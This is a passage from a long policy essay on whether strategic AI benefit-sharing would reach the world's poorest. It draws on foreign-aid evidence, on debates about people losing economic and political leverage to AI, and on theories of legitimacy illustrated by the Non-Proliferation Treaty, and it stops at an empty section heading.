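Only the increases in the election year and the second year of the term are statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the extra aid disappeared when the country lost its vote, whereas it should have lasted if the seat had only made other governments more aware of the country's poverty. Donors also used penalties. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the first Gulf War.

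International agencies also directed more money to Security Council members. Kuziemko and Werker found that UN development aid to members rose by about half in important years. Most of this came from the children's agency UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great influence. Dreher and colleagues describe later research which found that World Bank and IMF lending rose for temporary members that voted with the United States every time in a given year, but not for those that departed from the US position even once.

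Malawi has never held a seat on the UN Security Council, so donors have never had a reason to seek its vote there. A poor country that gets cheap access to AI because its vote or its minerals are useful to someone else should expect to pay more when they stop being useful.

### What strategic aid achieves

A clinic that a donor built to win a vote can still treat patients. Any judgment of whether strategic aid is worse than other aid has to start from the modest record of aid in general. Sebastian Galiani and colleagues studied 35 countries that became too rich for the World Bank's cheapest lending and then lost other aid too. They found that aid worth an extra 1% of national income raised growth by about 0.35 percentage points. Another study of 97 countries found no significant effect. Dreher and colleagues conclude that Western aid has either a small positive effect on growth or none. Estimates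 for Chinese aid are higher, but there are fewer of them. Aid for a specific purpose does better, and there is reasonable evidence that health and education aid has saved children's lives and put more of them in school.

Several studies suggest that political motives reduce even these benefits. World Bank projects were less likely to get good evaluations when a country received them while on the Security Council and in an economic crisis than when the same country received them at other times. Western aid also did less for a country's growth while it was on the council than while it was off. Christopher Kilby and Axel Dreher separated the aid that a recipient's need would predict from the rest. They found that growth was higher where countries received more of the aid predicted by need, and lower where they received more of the other aid.

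But one kind of political favouritism seems to have done no such harm. African leaders' home regions receive about twice as much Chinese aid while the leaders are in power. The projects in those regions increased light at night, a common sign of economic activity, about as much as projects elsewhere did.

Dreher and colleagues call the evidence mixed but lean towards the view that motives matter. They reason that only part of the aid a council member receives is political, so any harm from that part will be diluted in the totals researchers can observe. This is plausible, but the same reasoning could be used to dismiss almost any study that found no effect.

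One likely reason for the harm is that a donor buying a vote gets what it wants before anyone spends the money. When a country joins the Security Council, its leader's ethnic home regions get 26% more World Bank projects. A donor that cared about the vote might be less willing to annoy the leader by objecting than one that cared about the poor. Donors also help friendly governments directly. Countries whose UN votes were closer to America's got more aid before competitive elections, about $12 million more for each standard deviation of closeness.

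Less effective aid is still better than no aid. If a council member wastes half of its extra $16 million, it still has $8 million more to spend well. Whether poor people as a whole gain depends on where the $16 million came from. If the United States took it from a poorer country that had no vote to offer, poor people probably lost overall.

### The Marshall Plan

The Marshall Plan, one of the most admired aid programmes in history, was strategic. American officials feared that hungry Europeans would vote for communists. Between 1948 and 1951 the United States gave about $13 billion to 16 European countries, roughly 5% of one year's American output. Britain received about a quarter of the money and France about a fifth. The plan offered India nothing, although income per person there was perhaps a tenth of Britain's.

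Europeans were in need after the war, so the two rationales partly overlapped. The plan's effect on growth is less clear. Aid averaged less than 3% of the recipients' national income. If they had invested all of it at a return of 20% a year, their growth would have risen by about half a percentage point, when Western Europe was growing by more than 5%. The historian Alan Milward argued that recovery was already under way before the aid arrived. The economists J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen agreed that the sums were too small to explain the boom, but thought the conditions attached to them mattered more because they pushed governments towards stable budgets and open markets. Within Italy, however, provinces that received more reconstruction money had larger increases in farm output and industrial employment.

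South Korea is a better example for someone who cares about the worst off, because it was extremely poor in the 1950s. It was also on the front line of the Cold War, and between 1946 and 1978 it received almost as much American aid as all of Africa. It then became rich, though aid was only one of many causes, and growth took off in the 1960s as aid was declining. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is a counterexample. The United States gave it more than $1 billion under Mobutu Sese Seko because he opposed the Soviet Union. Mobutu became enormously wealthy, while most Zaireans got poorer.

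The donor was acting strategically in all of these cases. In Western Europe and South Korea, the strategy would have failed if ordinary people had stayed destitute, but Mobutu was useful to Washington for as long as he stayed in power, whatever happened to everyone else. To predict whether strategic money will help the poor, it seems more useful to ask whether the strategy depends on their being better off than to ask how strong the strategic motive is. Paying for disease surveillance in Malawi protects the donor only if Malawian clinics work, whereas a government can be paid to sign an AI treaty without its poor gaining anything.

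### Whether compassion can raise the money

The best argument for letting strategy direct the money may be that governments would otherwise give very little. The Senate approved the Marshall Plan by 69 votes to 17 in March 1948, less than a month after communists took power in Czechoslovakia. President Truman's Point Four programme, which offered technical help to poorer countries, began two years later with a budget in the tens of millions of dollars, although Truman also defended it partly on Cold War grounds.

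Some recent evidence supports the same view. When the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid in January 2025, it exempted military aid to Egypt and Israel from the start, along with emergency food aid, but programmes that supplied HIV drugs had to wait for a waiver. Strategic aid can also create its own supporters. *The Political Economy of U.S. Foreign Aid* (2009) notes that groups that gain from an open world economy tend to support aid. German exporters have had good reason to, since by one estimate each dollar of German aid led recipients to spend an extra 83 cents on German goods. American AI companies might similarly lobby for a programme that paid poor countries to use their models.

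The history of aid budgets only partly supports this argument. Rich countries' aid fell from 0.54% of their national income in 1961 to 0.21% in 2001, after the Cold War had ended. But much of the decline happened in the 1960s and early 1970s, when the Cold War was intense, and by 2022 the share had recovered to 0.36%. Dreher and colleagues also report that a growing share of aid has gone to poor countries in recent decades, and that several studies find aid did more for growth after the Cold War than during it.

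Compassion has sometimes led governments to spend very large sums. PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV and AIDS that President George W. Bush launched in 2003, has spent more than $100 billion, much of it in African countries with little strategic importance, including Malawi. It seems to have improved opinions of the United States in the countries it helped, but American aid to autocracies appears to have increased hostility among people who felt they were losing out. So a government that wants goodwill may sometimes gain more by paying attention to need.

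If the United States raised $10 billion for strategic AI sharing and distributed it as it has past aid, the poorest fifth of countries would get at most 5.25%, or $525 million. A programme based purely on need that sent them all its money would help them more if it raised more than $525 million. If strategic money also did half as much good per dollar, the need-based programme would have to raise only about $260 million. These rough figures somewhat understate how much strategic aid helps the poor, because many of the poorest people live in countries such as India and Nigeria, which are not among the poorest fifth. They still suggest that a strategic budget must be many times larger than a need-based one before the poor gain more from it.

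### What carries over to AI

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Alesina and Dollar and the 2024 review to support sharing technology instead of money. But much of the bias reported in those studies comes from how donors choose recipients, and a government can be just as strategic in choosing who gets its chips.

Favouring allies may do less harm to everyone else when the gift is software rather than money. Money given to Egypt can't also go to Malawi, but giving Egyptian teachers free access to a model takes almost nothing away from Malawian teachers. Chips are more like money, at least while they are scarce.

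Aid given for one purpose can also end up funding another. If a donor pays for a school that the government was going to build anyway, the government can spend what it saves on its army. Free AI tutoring would have the same effect on a government that had planned to buy it. This is less of a worry in Malawi, because the government probably wouldn't have bought any.

Aid research offers little evidence on whether paying a dangerous rival prevents war, which is the main argument for doing it. Most of these studies measure growth, schooling or child deaths in the countries that received the money, so they would not detect a war that a payment to China had prevented. The evidence is relevant only to the hope that strategic payments will also help the poor countries that receive them.

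Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI benefit sharing with foreign aid as forms of rivalry between the United States and China, but think benefit sharing may affect the world order more. Middle powers are important aid donors but weaker suppliers of AI. A country that falls out with the United States can still ask Japan or Sweden to fund a hospital, but it may be able to get a frontier model only from China.

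### China's offer

In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 29 founding states signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on the state-run site China.org.cn, presents the official case for it. China promises developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. It is also building AI application centres for members of regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The commentary adds that Chinese open-source models have made AI cheaper for developing countries.

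The training offer is small. If China divided the 1,000 places a year equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight. Even at a generous $10,000 a place, the whole programme of 5,000 places would cost $50 million, or 0.5% of the $10 billion in the opening example. The models are worth far more, but anyone can already download them.

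The commentary names three of the founders: Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The World Bank classifies none of them as a low-income country, though Pakistan has many very poor people. Others among the 29 may be poorer, but the offer, as the commentary describes it, doesn't give them priority. The commentary contrasts China's approach with American export controls and approvingly describes China as "weaving a web of mutual dependence". This aim is strategic, but it isn't obviously bad for the recipients, who may gain more if China needs them than if it pities them.

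China's record as a donor is better evidence than its promises. A study of 110 recipient countries between 2002 and 2016, cited by Dreher and colleagues, found that Chinese development finance responded more to recipients' human development than American or World Bank aid did. But China also uses aid to stop countries from recognising Taiwan. After Malawi switched its recognition from Taiwan to China at the end of 2007, China financed a road in the north, a parliament building, a conference centre, a university and a national stadium. The road and the university were probably useful to ordinary Malawians, but the parliament building and the conference centre were more useful to the people who had decided to switch.

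### American offers

American policy has relied more on sales than on gifts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Under it, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and federal agencies can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One of its stated aims is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The buyer still has to pay, and another loan is of little use to a government already deep in debt.

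The biggest beneficiaries of American chip policy have been rich. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The companies paid for the chips, so the benefit was permission to buy them. Average income in the Emirates is around 80 times Malawi's, but the Emirates can afford data centres and could have bought Chinese equipment instead.

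The nearest American equivalent to aid was the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which the State Department launched in September 2024 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Together they committed more than $100 million to give developing countries access to models and computing power, train people and build local datasets. Split evenly among the 811 million people in extreme poverty, $100 million would come to about 12 cents each.

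### A fund that neither power controls

The United Nations has proposed a third route. At the same conference in Shanghai, Secretary-General António Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). More than 20 countries, including China, had already nominated centres for a UN-supported network to build AI skills.

Dreher and colleagues report that international agencies pay more attention to poverty than individual governments do, which is some reason to send the money through them. However, UNICEF's generosity to Security Council members suggests that a powerful contributor can still influence an agency's decisions. A formula based on the number of extremely poor people in each country would make such influence harder. It would also give the United States and China less reason to contribute, because neither could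 use the money to reward its friends.

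## Whether those in need will still have leverage

Strategic payments go to people who can cause trouble, so what people in need get from them depends on how much trouble they can cause. If they can strike, vote out a government or withhold something that AI companies want, the stability and fairness rationales will often favour the same recipients. If they can do none of these things, they get nothing under the stability rationale, like the third state in the worked bargain, whose outside option was zero. AI might also take leverage away from people who have it now, and the vulnerability objection, which concerns people who can neither help nor harm, would then apply to most of humanity.

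### How people could lose their leverage

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, claims that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can remove them from power. AI that could do everyone's job would end the first reason and weaken the second. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to run. This could change without anyone planning a coup, as each company and government replaced people with AI because its competitors were doing so.

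Workers have leverage because employers need them. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to paying for labour. But if an AI system could do someone's job for ten cents an hour, no employer would have to pay more than that for the work, and a strike would only speed up the workers' replacement.

The weakest step is the assumption that AI can replace people at everything. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, tries to show mathematically that wages would fall to zero. In the simplest version, output depends on capital K, which includes AI, and on human labour L. The wage is what one more worker would add:

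w = βAK^α L^(β − 1)

Here A is productivity, and α and β measure how much capital and labour contribute. Since β is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the wage rises as firms replace workers and L falls. If β is 0.5, cutting employment by three-quarters doubles the wage of those who remain. In the model, production always needs some human labour, which makes the last few workers extremely valuable. Stiefenhofer mistakenly concludes that the wage approaches zero as L does. He later gets wages to fall by assuming that they decline as AI does more of the work.

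Whether those in need will still have leverage depends mainly on whether any necessary work will remain that only people can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, leaves this open. If such work remains, people with the scarce abilities it requires may capture most of the gains. If not, the owners of data centres may. Even if such work remains, the people who can do it are unlikely to be the poorest.

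Taxpayers have leverage because a government that depends on their taxes gains when they are healthy and educated. Drago and Laine compare a government that depended on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which depends on oil or minerals. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries' revenues began to look more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that what they call the "intelligence curse" had begun.

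Oil money does not always make governments neglect their people. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, while most people in the mineral-rich Democratic Republic of the Congo are destitute. A reader of *the intelligence curse an essay series* on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways to show what good institutions achieve. Drago and Laine also compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which are more alike. Each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they face a credible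 threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such rulers can stop sharing later, and that AI surveillance and drones could remove the threat.

Existing institutions also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI has a similar effect, poor people in India may be more likely to keep their leverage than those in Congo.

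Soldiers and police have leverage because they can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup. Kulveit and colleagues fear that autonomous weapons would weaken this check, and that AI surveillance would let a government stop protests before they grew. Ancient warfare offers a rough precedent. When weapons were made of bronze, which was scarce, a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and economic inequality fell. AI weapons could, like bronze, concentrate military power in a small elite.

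This step assumes that the machines will obey the ruler without much human help. If they need a lot of help, the few people who run them could threaten a coup. That would make the ruler less secure but leave the poor no better off.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers and assume that AI policing would hold off a revolt. Jedlička's counterexamples include the Swing Riots, in which English farm labourers, some of the poorest people in the country, destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. The authorities hanged 19 of them and transported about 500 to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the revolt the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because the machines did not return on the same scale. However, small crowds could reach threshing machines in barns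 all over the countryside, whereas data centres are far fewer and much easier to guard.

The worst off never had most of this leverage. A landless labourer in Malawi cannot strike against an American AI company, pays no American taxes and does not serve in the American army. The intelligence curse would mainly put Americans in the position Malawians are already in. Malawians could still lose aid, because American voters with no leverage could no longer press their government to give it.

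### Votes against data centres

People do not have to be economically useful to vote. Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, yet rich countries spend around 8% of their output on public pensions, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but matter less, with politicians relying on AI to advise them and draft their laws. That could happen, but voters have recently used their power against AI companies with some success.

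AI companies need land, water and electricity for their data centres, and local voters can sometimes block construction. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They favoured restriction in 40 of them (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio, for industrial use. By mid-November, 46 of the year's 47 measures had gone against data centres (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026).

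The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of large projects by 325 votes to 105, but the measure would not have affected the data centre the town had already approved (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

These results show more about public feeling than about power. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding, and a company that loses in one town can try another. If moving to its second-choice site would cost the company $50 million, the first town can demand up to that much to let it build, but it can demand almost nothing if the second site is just as good. Towns gain much more leverage when most of them refuse at once. That may be starting to happen, though state legislatures can usually overrule towns.

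Voters can also use this power to get better terms. Perry, Ohio, will require developers of the largest data centres to give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax breaks. But the guarantees protect people who live nearby, not people in Malawi, who can't vote in Ohio.

### Minerals and markets

Some very poor countries can withhold something the world needs. Congo supplies about 75% of the world's cobalt, a metal used mainly in batteries, according to an Associated Press figure cited in Voltgrid News' *Congo Cobalt Export Suspension Starts Nov. 30; AP Cites 75% of Supply* (2026). The World Bank estimated that nearly three-quarters of Congo's population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

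Congo has used this leverage. It halted cobalt exports for much of 2025, and the price more than doubled. It then allowed limited exports, capped at 96,600 tonnes (Ncube, 2026, *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper*). Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the presidency expected large revenue gains that year, despite pressure from Chinese mining companies.

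Buyers soon regained some bargaining power. In September, Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) pointed to weak demand and a surge in new shipments. Congo suspended exports again on 30 November, with no end date, to curb oversupply and support falling prices, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

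Withholding a mineral is expensive for the country that does it. Congo exported 41,100 tonnes of cobalt in the first half of 2026, 59% below the 2024 peak. To earn as much as before from exports that low, it needs a price about 2.4 times as high. Unsold cobalt keeps its value only if there is still demand for it later, and battery makers can switch to designs that contain none. Congo therefore has a weaker position than the Netherlands, whose chip-making machines have no good substitute.

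Congo's leverage also belongs to its government rather than its poor. In June 2026 the regulator said it would take back unused cobalt export quotas and give them to a state-controlled body, according to Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026). The government could spend the proceeds on clinics, but nothing obliges it to. Many poor Congolese dig cobalt by hand and lose income when exports stop. Congo's ban on exporting copper and cobalt concentrates, reported in Reuters' *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026), might help them more. The ban is meant to make companies process the concentrates in Congo, which could create jobs, but the jobs would last only while companies needed people to do them.

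Countries can also charge for access to their customers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to bill for their models. Governments would collect it where people use the AI rather than where the company is based, so countries with no AI industry would get some of the revenue. Cloud companies would check the amounts, which would make it harder for AI companies to move their profits to tax havens.

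This would help India far more than Malawi. About 0.2% of people in low-income countries use ChatGPT. At that rate, Malawi, with 22 million people, would have 44,000 users. If they all paid $20 a month, a 10% tax would raise about $1 million a year, or 5 cents per Malawian. If Malawi asked for much more, AI companies could leave and lose very little. Irwin and colleagues also consider the objection that AI superpowers could veto such taxes, and a small country would find a veto hard to resist.

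### Cheaper disruption by small groups

Capable AI could also make it easier for small groups to carry out catastrophic attacks, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. If it does, people with no army, vote or minerals could become dangerous, and rich countries would have a selfish reason to care about how those people live.

The threat of violence is a poor substitute for the leverage that strikes and votes provide. It would give leverage to a few violent people rather than the poor as a whole, and those few might not be poor themselves. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková found that Hezbollah fighters who died in action were less likely to be poor than other Lebanese. A government has little reason to think that sending cash to Malawian farmers would stop attacks by people like these fighters.

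Rich countries may also respond to the danger by restricting access to AI instead of sharing it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking chips, protecting model weights and checking the identities of people who want dangerous capabilities. These are sensible precautions, but if governments applied them crudely, they could make AI harder to get for millions of harmless people in poor countries with weak controls.

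### Giving people something to withhold

Most plans for a world without jobs would give people money. Stiefenhofer suggests a universal basic income, taxes on AI capital, and public or cooperative ownership of AI. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could stop the payments. Drago and Laine think people should worry about any arrangement that leaves them powerless, even a comfortable one. They want people to stay economically useful and able to displace those in charge.

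Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each citizen hold a unique key to a share of the country's computing power. Only that person could activate the share or lease it out, and they could refuse to do either, as workers can refuse to work. They describe the proposal in only a few sentences, so its details are open.

Suppose the United States gave each of its 340 million people a key to a tenth of an advanced chip that rents for $2 an hour. Leasing out that share all year would earn each person about $1,750. If each chip cost $30,000, the scheme would cost roughly $1 trillion, plus buildings and electricity. The same scheme for Malawi would cost about $66 billion, five times the country's annual output, so somebody else would have to pay for it. Chips also wear out and go out of date, so whoever paid would have to keep replacing them.

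One person who withheld a tenth of a chip would achieve nothing. If citizens' chips made up a fifth of the country's computing power and half of all citizens withheld theirs, the country would lose a tenth of its computing power. That could hurt AI companies, but a general strike today could do much more damage. Withholding chips would also be hardest for the people who most needed leverage. Someone with savings could give up $1,750 a year, but a Malawian who had been living on $600 a year would lose three-quarters of their new, much larger income. Citizens would need something like a union with a strike fund.

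### If a government is determined to take it back

A key protects its owner only if nobody else can run the chip. A determined government could order data centres to bypass the keys or force people to hand them over. It could also build new data centres without keys until the citizens' share was too small to matter. Poor people might sell their keys cheaply, as many Russians sold their vouchers in the 1990s, unless the law prevented it.

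A government can force people to work, but it is hard to make them work well, because their skills are in their heads. Key holders would lack this advantage, because the chips would sit in buildings that soldiers could seize. Keeping the chips in several countries would protect citizens from their own government but expose them to the other governments. The keys would probably work best in a country with honest courts and elections, where the government is less likely to try to take them away.

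Giving people their own computing power would still help. A legislature can cut a payment with one vote, but seizing computing power from millions of people would be slow, visible and likely to provoke resistance, which might give courts and voters time to stop it.

This kind of leverage would also create new dangers. A foreign government could steal keys or pay people to withhold their chips during a crisis, and a faction could threaten to cut off computing power that hospitals rely on. Some countries already require notice before strikes in essential services, and similar rules could apply to the keys. The rules might exempt hospitals and power grids from cutoffs altogether, which would make withholding safer but weaken the threat.

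The keys could also put a country at a disadvantage in an AI race. If Americans could switch off a tenth of their country's computing power while Chinese citizens could switch off none of China's, American officials would see the keys as a weakness. Drago and Laine expect similar pressure against a basic income, since a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for one could fall behind its competitors. An agreement between the leading powers to slow down would reduce this pressure.

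A government that cared only about stability would have little reason to give poor people leverage, because it would rather have fewer people who could threaten it. But once they had leverage, it would have a reason to keep paying them. People who want AI's gains to reach the worst off could use this to make sharing last, but they would first have to win the argument on grounds of fairness.

Citizens may have limited time to demand a share of AI's gains. Irwin and colleagues urge governments to tax AI before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, and the same reasoning applies to the keys to computing power. Americans can still strike and vote for a share of that power. Malawians can't put the same pressure on the United States, so someone with more leverage would have to demand a share for them.

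## Whether buying off the powerful undermines legitimacy

People who get nothing from an AI deal because they have no leverage may still have to live under its rules. Suppose the United States and China agreed to divide AI's gains between them and to stop everyone else from training frontier models. A Malawian farmer, or a Brazilian engineer planning to open a laboratory, could ask what gave the two countries the right to do that. If enough people concluded that they had no such right, the deal might also become harder to enforce.

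These worries correspond to two senses of legitimacy that Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it really has the right to make rules and penalise those who break them, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An institution can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A false rumour can destroy trust in a well-run fund, and people may revere a ruler who has no right to govern them.

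Both kinds of legitimacy differ from serving people's interests. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to do so without checking whether each rule is useful. Buchanan and Keohane think support of this kind may last longer than support based on self-interest, because interests change and threats weaken. They also treat legitimacy as a less demanding standard than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and progress towards it needs working institutions, so refusing to support any institution until it was fully just would undermine that progress.

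### What a truce lacks

In his later work, Rawls contrasted stability "for the right reasons" with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. His best-known example of such a truce was religious toleration in Europe after the Reformation. In France, it ended after the balance of power shifted. The Edict of Nantes of 1598 let French Protestants worship in many places and keep garrisons in fortified towns. The crown took away the garrisons after defeating the Protestants in the 1620s, and Louis XIV revoked what remained of the edict in 1685. Toleration is stable for the right reasons when each side would continue it even after becoming strong enough to end it, because each believes it is right.

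A scheme that pays parties according to the threat they pose is a modus vivendi by design. If China's best engineers emigrated and its AI programme fell apart, American officials would have good reason to stop paying. The French crown took three decades to become strong enough to disarm the Protestants, but the balance of power in AI could change much faster.

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher who distrusted grand theories of justice, set a lower bar for legitimacy than Rawls did. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he argued that politics must first secure order and safety. But a state that terrorises people to do this creates the kind of danger it is supposed to remove, so a state must also justify its power to everyone it rules. Sparta, for example, declared war every year on the helots, the serfs who farmed its land, and Williams thought this was closer to a war between enemies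 than to a government ruling its subjects. He added that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced it.

Officials could tell the Malawian farmer, "Paying China makes you safer." That reason appeals to the farmer's own interests and, if true, partly meets Williams's demand. By contrast, telling the farmer "You get nothing because you cannot hurt us" only describes who has power. Officials may therefore be able to justify a ban on dangerous training to Malawians but not how they divided the money. Opinion polls would not settle whether the arrangement is legitimate if American and Chinese models taught most of the world's children and wrote much of its news, because the two powers could then be producing the approval themselves.

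Buchanan and Keohane's standard is the easiest for a scheme that buys off the powerful to meet. They ask that a global institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, that no feasible alternative offer much greater benefits, and that the institution follow its declared aims and procedures. Meeting each condition strengthens an institution's claim to legitimacy, but they don't treat any of them as a strict requirement. They also presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and they want outsiders to have enough information to challenge its goals.

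Paying China to close a dangerous project violates nobody's basic rights, although paying North Korea's government might fund violations. If the payment prevents a race that nothing else would prevent, it also does well when judged by its benefits. The scheme is most likely to fail on honesty, because officials would be tempted to advertise it as sharing AI with all humanity while paying countries according to the danger they pose. For comparison, Buchanan and Keohane cite the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose officials in the 1990s enforced lending conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons.

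Poor countries' signatures on an AI pact would add less legitimacy than one might expect. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak state hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would hurt it so much. The same would be true of a country that had to join an AI pact to get cheap models.

Buchanan and Keohane, however, warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh come close to this when they pass responsibility for unjust trade rules to whoever can act. On Buchanan and Keohane's view, a body that paid China to leave the AI race and did nothing for Malawi might be unjust but still have the right to enforce its safety rules.

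### What makes people trust international bodies

Ordinary people may not judge legitimacy by the philosophers' standards. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested what raises confidence in the United Nations and the IMF. They surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read a sentence about one of the organisations, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group rated their confidence without reading anything. The table shows how much each kind of description raised average confidence.

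| | Democratic | Technocratic | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Procedure** | 0.43 (open decision-making) | 0.46 (efficient decision-making) | 0.26 (equal say) |
| **Results** | 0.53 (effects on democracy within countries) | 0.37 (solving the problem) | 0.38 (equal sharing of benefits) |

All six effects are statistically significant. On average, descriptions of results raised confidence by 0.43 points and descriptions of procedure by 0.38, so neither clearly matters more. Fairness had the smallest average effect, 0.32 points compared with 0.48 for democracy, but the figures are probably too close to rank reliably. The largest effect is about the size of the control group's gap in confidence between the Security Council and the IMF.

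The results also differ by subject. For the IMF, every description except equal say raised confidence. For the UN's work on military conflict, only the two descriptions about democracy had a detectable effect, and for its work on climate change none did. These comparisons use less data, so they could miss modest effects. Still, they suggest that people may excuse unfairness in a peace deal that they would resent in an economic fund. If so, a payment to China might do less damage when a government openly presents it as security policy instead of calling it benefit sharing.

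Nobody in the experiment read about an organisation that paid countries for being dangerous. The nearest evidence is a study by Tana Johnson, cited by Dellmuth and colleagues, which found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. The experiment's sentence about fair results also described equal shares, not priority for the worst off. The survey took place online, when only a little over 40% of Filipinos used the internet, so it provides very little evidence of what the poorest people think.

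*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a newer experiment that asked about AI directly. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary AI rules. Putting safety ahead of innovation made a rule 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. People also preferred international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points, and most strongly for military AI. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom shared this preference for international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A pact made by the United States and China alone would therefore go against public opinion mainly in countries that had no part in making it.

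### Five countries that could keep the bomb

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the longest test of an openly unequal bargain. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations towards disarmament.

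The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave a privileged status to countries that had already built nuclear weapons. But its cut-off date meant that no country could gain that status by testing a bomb later. A closed list of this kind would discourage others from making threats in order to be bought off.

The list has not stayed entirely closed in practice. India never joined the treaty, and its foreign minister denounced it as "nuclear apartheid". India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, and the United States and others imposed sanctions. In 2008, at American urging, the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their restrictions. India kept its weapons and still got much of the civilian nuclear trade that other countries had received for giving up the bomb.

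Even so, the treaty has lasted well. Almost every country joined, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. During its first half-century, only North Korea announced it was leaving. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though the end of the Cold War probably explains more of that than the treaty does.

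However, the five recognised powers still have their weapons and are modernising them. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for every country. Its preamble criticises the slow pace of disarmament. More than 70 countries, including Malawi, have joined the treaty, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons has.

The ban treaty's supporters were protesting against an unfair bargain, but no state left the older treaty to join the new one. The ban treaty's preamble calls the older treaty the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. Most supporters had good reason to keep the bargain while complaining about it, because they could not build a bomb or did not want one, and they were safer if their neighbours had none.

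The survival of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the case for buying off the powerful, but less than it might seem. American protection kept some countries from wanting a bomb, and the fear of sanctions deterred others, so the treaty's survival does not show that its members thought the five recognized nuclear powers had a right to their privileged status. The treaty also offered the other members help with civilian nuclear technology, which the first American and Soviet drafts did not. An AI pact that shared gains only with dangerous countries would be more like those drafts than the treaty that nearly every country signed.

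### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

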